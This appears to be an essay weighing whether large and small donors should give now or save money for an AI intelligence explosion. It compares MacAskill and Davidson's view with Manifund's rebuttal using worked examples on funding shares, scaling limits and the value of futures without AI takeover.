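In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought in July 2026, MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who both now work there, argued that large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it. They think a donor who takes AI seriously could plausibly multiply an investment by 10 to 100, because the market hasn't priced in such an explosion. And once AI systems can replace human workers, a foundation could buy research on biosecurity, on what happens inside AI systems, or even on population ethics, without finding and hiring people.

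Carol N (2026) replied the next month for Manifund, a charitable funding platform, in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. In a draft that Forethought had shown to Manifund and a few others, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30–50% is closer. In late November 2026, the draft was still not listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, so the 5% may not be his settled view.

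If the fund earns nothing in the meantime, spending 5% of it by the end of 2029 means spending about 1.5% a year, and spending 30–50% means 10–18% a year. By the formula above, MacAskill's figure fits a donor who expects the value of a given amount of spending to stay level or rise very slightly, while Manifund's fits one who expects it to fall by 8–17% a year. If the fund grows quickly, the same sums are smaller shares of it, and MacAskill's 5% then fits only a donor who expects that value to rise clearly. "Value" here covers everything that changes what the money can do, so these rates alone don't show how much of the disagreement is about hingeyness.

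Very little of the argument over whether to give now or invest is about returns. Manifund accepts that AI investments could do extremely well. One reader was more sceptical, and wondered why people who can find such returns don't start a trading firm. If the returns are real, the good done per dollar would have to fall much further before a small donor did better by giving now, since a tenfold gain makes up for a 90% fall. We assumed a 90% fall when AGI arrives, so on those numbers giving now and investing would do equal good.

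Manifund's main reply is that a donor who waits will provide a much smaller share of the funding. Suppose you could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. If you wait, your $1 billion grows to $10 billion. But other donors who hold AI shares are about to start giving $100 billion a year, and their money also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion, so your share falls from 50% to about 1%.

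The tenfold return doesn't change this result, because $1 billion added to $100 billion is also about 1% of the total. The whole effect comes from the new donors. The result also depends little on Manifund's simple rule that impact is proportional to your share of the funding. With logarithmic returns instead, your money adds 0.69 units of good now ($\ln 2$) and 0.01 later.

The example depends heavily on how much money will arrive and what it will pay for. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's, reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe expects the AI boom to add $37–100 billion a year in intended giving. Manifund used the top of that range. A respondent in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* considers about $400 billion in assets and spending of around 10% a year reasonable guesses, though both are highly uncertain. Together they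 give $40 billion a year. These sums cover every cause. If a tenth of the $40 billion went to the causes you care about, your share would fall from a half to a sixth.

It's also unclear when the money will come. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. But the founders can revoke their pledges, and Washington Jewish Week's *The Promise of Billions* says there is no full timetable for when the money will reach anyone. One philanthropy adviser told Spear's that he had not yet seen hard evidence of billions going to the large problems. In Manifund's example, this doubt weakens the case for giving now but doesn't overturn it. If there is a 50% chance that the new donors never appear, and existing donors hold the same shares as you, your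 average share after waiting is about 25%, still half of what it is today.

MacAskill and Davidson list crowding by new money as an objection to their own view. Their answer has to be that the capacity to use money will also grow. If AI labour lets a field make good use of a hundred times as much money, a hundredfold increase in funding need not lower the value of a dollar. They also expect a period of unusually cheap opportunities, which people who adapt quickly can take before large institutions catch up.

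Manifund doubts that anyone can scale up giving so fast. New organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and funders need to see how earlier grants turned out. Consider a donor with $10 billion who wants to give $5 billion a year at the height of an intelligence explosion, and who can at most double their giving each year without wasting money. If they give 5% of their money by the end of 2029, or about $150 million a year, they will need five more years to reach $5 billion a year. They will need only two if they give 40%, or about $1.2 billion a year. If the explosion lasts two years, the donor can use the money well only if they gave the larger share before 2030.

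MacAskill shares this worry. He says his argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on learning from the real world in steps that AI labour cannot speed up. Manifund also quotes him as saying that the best use of money today is often to make later giving faster and more effective, which is close to what Founders Pledge called investment-like giving. Manifund agrees and adds that ordinary grants already do this by creating organisations and experience. If so, the two sides could agree about hingeyness and still recommend different spending.

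### Where the two sides disagree about hingeyness

The remaining disagreement is about whether donors will still be able to influence anything important by then. MacAskill suggests that a foundation could eventually hand its work to an aligned AI. Manifund objects that humans would already have lost much of their influence by that stage, and it would rather spend money while people still have some power and some control over AI. Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter on the post, thinks that after an intelligence explosion humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding, and that an extra dollar will do little in either case.

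This leaves out the case MacAskill cares about most, in which humanity survives but is heading for a future much worse than it could be. Carol N says MacAskill thinks the futures in which we survive differ so widely in value that aiming for the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. Earlier in the year, he estimated for Forethought that a future without takeover would have only about 5% of the best possible value. If we have an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, raising that chance by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of the best possible value. Raising the value of futures without takeover by one percentage point gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is sixteen times as much. With Taylor's higher estimate of about 20%, it is four times as much.

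That doesn't mean the second point is as easy to gain as the first, or that it will cost less to gain during the explosion than before. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a conversation between MacAskill and Taylor that October, discusses the problems that would remain after avoiding takeover and how money might help with them, even once superintelligence exists. Someone who accepts their outlook can expect hingeyness to stay high through the arrival of AGI, or even to peak then, while someone who mainly fears takeover has to expect it to fall. Donors with the same timelines can therefore expect hingeyness to move in opposite directions, depending on what they are trying to achieve.

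Some opportunities close early on either view. MacAskill thinks donors should take the good ones available now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year. Manifund thinks there is much more to fund, including work on American elections, where it expected total spending to reach $20 billion in 2026 and more in 2028. The winners may be in office when an intelligence explosion begins, and later donations can't change who won. The commenter who quoted Mowshowitz also wants to test crops under simulated nuclear winter and build pilot factories well before AGI, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics may be highest around when AGI arrives. Such tests take years, so, like the six-year safeguard, they have to start before the danger arrives.

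The size of the donor matters as much as any of this. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Founders Pledge made its recommendation to individual donors and thought it was less valid above $100 million.

Suppose the first $300 million spent each year does 10 units of good per dollar and any further money does 1, while a dollar invested until the intelligence explosion will do 4. A donor with $20 billion should spend $300 million and save most of the rest. A donor with $1 million should give all of it now, unless larger donors have already spent this year's $300 million. In that case, the small donor's money would do 1 unit of good per dollar now or 4 later, so waiting is better. Hoeijmakers was writing for donors with less than $100 million. For them, whether this year's best opportunities still have room for more money may matter more than whether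 next year will be as hingey.
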